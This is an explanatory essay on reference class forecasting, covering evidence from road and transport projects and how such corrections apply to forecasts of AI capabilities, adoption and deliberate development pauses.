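*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) uses the records of 25 roads. The median schedule overrun, measured from the government's acceptance of a project in outline, was 26%, and about a fifth of projects overran by more than 75%. A new road with a six-year plan would therefore have an even chance of opening within about 7.6 years and about an 80% chance of opening within 10.5. The mean overrun was 58%, more than twice the median, because a few roads were extremely late.

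The correction also depends on when the planners made their estimate. Estimates made once a Hong Kong road was ready for construction companies to bid on had a median overrun of only 8%, so adding 26% at that stage would usually have been too much.

Forecasters should depart from the middle of the reference class only if they have evidence that their case is different. Flyvbjerg would allow planners a smaller correction if they could show that they estimate much better than their colleagues did, and would require a larger one if they estimate worse. Confidence in the new plan isn't evidence, since the planners of the late projects were confident too. Kahneman's curriculum team had evidence only for a larger correction, because its expert thought the team was slightly below average.

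The method should also make the forecaster less certain. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), it moves the best guess towards the class average and widens the range around it to match the spread of outcomes in the class. A forecaster who doubles the estimated time but treats the new date as firm has corrected only the best guess.

### What the tests found

In Hong Kong, the researchers tested their cost corrections by leaving out each of 18 roads in turn and forecasting its cost from the other 17. The allowance meant to be enough half the time was enough for nine roads, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14, or 78%. These results show that the 18 roads were similar to one another, but future roads may differ.

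*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) also provides evidence from real forecasts. It covers 107 large transport projects in Britain, which made the method compulsory in 2003, and the United States, which did not. British projects approved after the change cost an average of 5% more than budgeted, compared with 38% in an earlier government study of large public projects. About 62% of them stayed within budgets that planners had set to give a 50% chance of doing so. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

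Park's comparison is encouraging, but it shows that budgets became more realistic, not that building became cheaper. The earlier study was not limited to transport, and Park left out cancelled projects. With the correction, the median British project finished 5% under budget, but the worst still cost 176% more than planned.

The evidence on schedules is thinner, because Britain's transport department applies reference class forecasting only to costs. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives: simulating the plan many times and extrapolating from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

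Reference class forecasting doesn't always help. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found mixed results. Batselier and Vanhoucke found an advantage only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Iceland's road agency had little to gain because its forecasts were already good. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, the method would have prevented some bad investments but also rejected some good ones, and it did not improve the projects' economic performance overall.

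There is no formula for deciding which projects are similar enough to compare. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects alike for their 2021 paper, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*. Cantarelli and colleagues report that matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate, but also less reliable, because fewer projects matched. A strict definition of similarity leaves only a handful of projects when there are 52 to choose from.

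### Which class does AI belong to?

Suppose a developer expects an AI system to have a certain capability in 12 months. The table adjusts that date using several records of past forecasts.

| Reference class | What happened | 12 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion | Took 40 years instead of ten | 48 months |
| Software projects at Landmark Graphics | Took twice as long as estimated, on average | 24 months |
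| Recent promises by AI company leaders | Took one to three times as long | 12 to 36 months |
| *AI 2027*, as scored in July 2026 | Progress ran at 75% of the forecast pace | 16 months |
| Dated technology forecasts in general | As often early as late | 12 months, with a wide range |
| Todd's FrontierMath forecast of August 2025 | Took about four months at most instead of 16 | 3 months or less |

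The best argument for using delays in past software projects to correct an AI forecast is that AI developers are software engineers, who forget tasks and underestimate faults as other engineers do. There is also plenty of data on software delays. But training a more capable model is partly an experiment, so a team can finish every planned task and still not get the result it wanted. Several companies are also trying at once, so a delay at one may not delay the first success.

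Earlier inventions are a good reference class for forecasting when AI will be widely used, because AI also needs complements such as trained staff and new procedures. They are little help in predicting when a system will first be able to do something. A correction based on them would add years to the forecast date for a capability instead of multiplying the time until that date, and the number of years has fallen for newer technologies.

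Old AI forecasts come from the same field as current ones, and the forecasters faced many of the same temptations to promise too much. But Simon and Newell had no modern computers or training methods. The Hong Kong researchers excluded projects from before 1993 because the government changed how it estimated costs that year, and one could exclude the AI forecasts of the 1950s for a similar reason. This reasoning also suits optimists, who can use it to discard most of the failures.

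Recent benchmark results concern the systems people are forecasting, but they cover a short period and mostly tasks that are easy to score. They deserve the most weight in forecasts of similar tests over the next year or two, and much less in forecasts for 2040 or for work that nobody can check automatically.

Someone who chooses a reference class after deciding on the answer can justify almost any date in the table. Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing the class before calculating and reporting the result for more than one class. Dividing the forecast into stages also helps, because software projects may be the right comparison for installing a system even if they are the wrong one for inventing it.

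### A worked example in three stages

A company says that its AI agent will be able to do a certain office job in six months. Its first customer plans to spend another six months connecting the agent to its own systems. When will half of the firms that employ people in this job be using such agents?

For the capability, we can assume from the record of company leaders' promises that the agent will take one, two or three times as long as promised, with equal probability. For the integration, we can assume a 60% chance that it takes the planned six months, a 30% chance that it takes twice as long and a 10% chance that it takes five times as long. The median is then the planned time and the mean is 1.7 times that, which is close to what Bernhardsson found for software estimates.

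The spread to other firms is the least certain stage. Coding assistants spread widely among programmers in one to four years, while Narayanan expects AI to take a couple of decades to transform the economy. The example assumes the spread is equally likely to take two, five or 14 years, counted from the first customer's successful integration.

| Stage | Possible durations in months | Median | Mean |
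|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6, 12 or 18 | 12 | 12 |
| First integration | 6, 12 or 30 | 6 | 10.2 |
| Spread to half of the firms | 24, 60 or 168 | 60 | 84 |
| Sum | 36 to 216 | 78 | 106.2 |

If the stages are independent, the agent has an 80% chance of working at the first customer within 2 years. Widespread use could take from 3 to 18 years, with about an 87% chance of taking between 3.5 and 16 years.

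The medians for each stage add up to six and a half years, but the mean total is nearly nine. As with a list of software tasks, adding medians leaves out the long delays. Here, those delays add about four months to the mean for the integration stage and 24 months to the mean for the spread stage.

The lengths of the stages may be correlated, since an unreliable agent would probably arrive late, be hard to install and spread slowly. This correlation would leave the mean total unchanged but make very short and very long totals more likely.

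All these probabilities are assumptions, and the one about how quickly the technology spreads matters most. Even if the capability took three times as long as promised, that would add only a year to a total that could vary by 15 years. The example also assumes that the company won't beat its own date, though the recent record gives no good reason to rule that out.

### When a correction makes the forecast worse

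Some forecasts extend a measured trend instead of adding up the estimated time for each step of a plan. Suppose AI can complete 12-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months. It will reach 96 hours after three doublings, or 12 months. The trend already includes past delays, because each measurement was taken after any delays the developers had. Stretching the forecast to 18 months to allow for a typical overrun would mean predicting that the doubling time will rise from four months to six.

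That might happen, but we would need separate evidence for it. A better way to correct an extrapolation is to try other plausible trends, as Lifland and colleagues did. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, for example, three doublings would take 16.5 months instead of 12.

A correction can also count the same delay twice. The Hong Kong corrections apply to estimates without a safety margin. When the researchers included the margins that planners had added, the early cost estimates tended to be too high. An AI company may also have added a margin before announcing a date, in which case a full correction would be too large.

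A forecaster who adds up stages can also count the same time twice. Some adoption studies measure lags from invention, so those lags already include the time engineers spent turning the invention into a product. Adding a separate allowance for product development counts that time again.

Forecasts from people who have tended to be too cautious should be moved earlier or left alone. A few surprises don't establish a lasting bias. Fast progress surprised the AI Futures Project twice in 2026, but its *AI 2027* had been too optimistic about 2025. A good forecaster may also have corrected the mistake already. Todd, for example, stopped drawing straight lines through benchmark scores, so correcting his newer forecasts for that error would make them too early.

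### Adding time for unknown obstacles

Many people add time to a forecast because something unexpected usually goes wrong. If the forecast is based on a good reference class, this counts the same delay twice. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that past outcomes already reflect every risk that affected the projects, including those nobody had identified in advance.

Without a good reference class, it makes more sense to allow for the unexpected. Some AI forecasters object to allowing only for obstacles, because an unknown discovery could also speed up progress. They would widen the forecast's range in both directions instead of moving the whole forecast later.

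Widening a forecast's range around the same median makes an early arrival more likely, whereas only adding time makes it less likely. Suppose a forecaster's median is four years, with a 10% chance of less than two and a 10% chance of more than eight. Keeping the median at four years, the forecaster could widen the range so that the same 10% chances apply to less than one year and more than 16. If the distribution is lognormal, the chance of arrival within two years then rises from 10% to 26%, and the mean rises from 4.6 years to 7.2.

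The right approach depends on the kind of work. Every step in connecting an agent to a hospital's records has to succeed, so a surprise there will more often add work than remove it. When researchers can reach a capability by several routes, a surprise may open a faster one. In the worked example, a forecaster could reasonably widen the range for the capability stage in both directions and the range for the integration stage mostly towards delay.

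### AI that speeds up its own development

AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, whereas a half-built dam doesn't help engineers finish the other half. If progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, then progress that used to take 12 months would take six.

This correction applies only to forecasts that assume the older pace. A trend fitted to results from late 2026 already includes much of the speed-up from AI, so applying the whole speed-up would count that part twice. If AI's contribution keeps growing, though, even the recent trend will be too slow.

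Faster research also does little to shorten the later stages. In the worked example, halving the time needed to reach the capability would bring widespread use forward by an average of six months, out of almost nine years. The effect would be much larger if the better AI could also install itself and was reliable enough for firms to adopt it sooner.

### Deliberate delay

AI companies may choose to slow down, whereas dams and software projects mostly run late against their managers' wishes. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its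 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continued, so the later training run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Adding the full 42 days to forecasts of these capabilities would overstate the estimated delay at least 14-fold.

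A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has also proposed a legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that 60-day waits of this kind would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits by 37. The total exceeds a single wait because the rule applies repeatedly, but it stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models were needed and each 14-day wait held up all work, the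 total delay would be 84 days.

These estimates are rough. Lifland, Gould and Bostock all relied on the AI Futures Project's modelling, which had assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that METR reported in November. The effect on the whole industry depends on competitors. If another company is three months behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, a longer delay at Anthropic can postpone the first arrival of a capability by at most three months.

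Governments could impose much longer delays. The AI Futures Project has proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), favours slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". We can't use past overruns to predict which policy governments will choose.

Separate forecasts with and without a major slowdown are clearer than an average of the two. Suppose a capability would arrive in 2028, but there is a one-in-five chance of an agreement that would delay it to 2038. The average arrival date is 2030, but the capability would actually arrive either two years before that or eight years after.

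### Preparing for early or late arrival

The best date to prepare for depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose a college trains people for the office job in the example. Its students will learn skills that employers no longer want if it changes its courses too late, and they will miss out on jobs that still exist if it changes them too early.

Let u be the cost of each month of being unprepared, and w the cost of each month of having prepared too soon. Postponing the change by a month costs u if widespread use has already arrived and saves w if it has not. The college should therefore be ready by the date at which

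chance that widespread use has arrived = w ÷ (w + u).

If being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too early, the college should be ready by the date with a 10% chance of arrival, which is three and a half years away. A supplier might lose four times as much from each month of idle capacity as from each month of missed sales. It should plan for the date with an 80% chance, which is 15 and a half years away. The college and the supplier should prepare 12 years apart, even if they agree on the forecast, because being early or late affects them differently.

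They also need to prepare for the right stage. A security agency worried that criminals will misuse the agent can't wait until half of all firms have adopted it, because a single criminal group may be able to misuse it as soon as the capability exists. The agency needs to be ready by the company's six-month date, or possibly earlier, and adding the usual delay could leave it unprepared.
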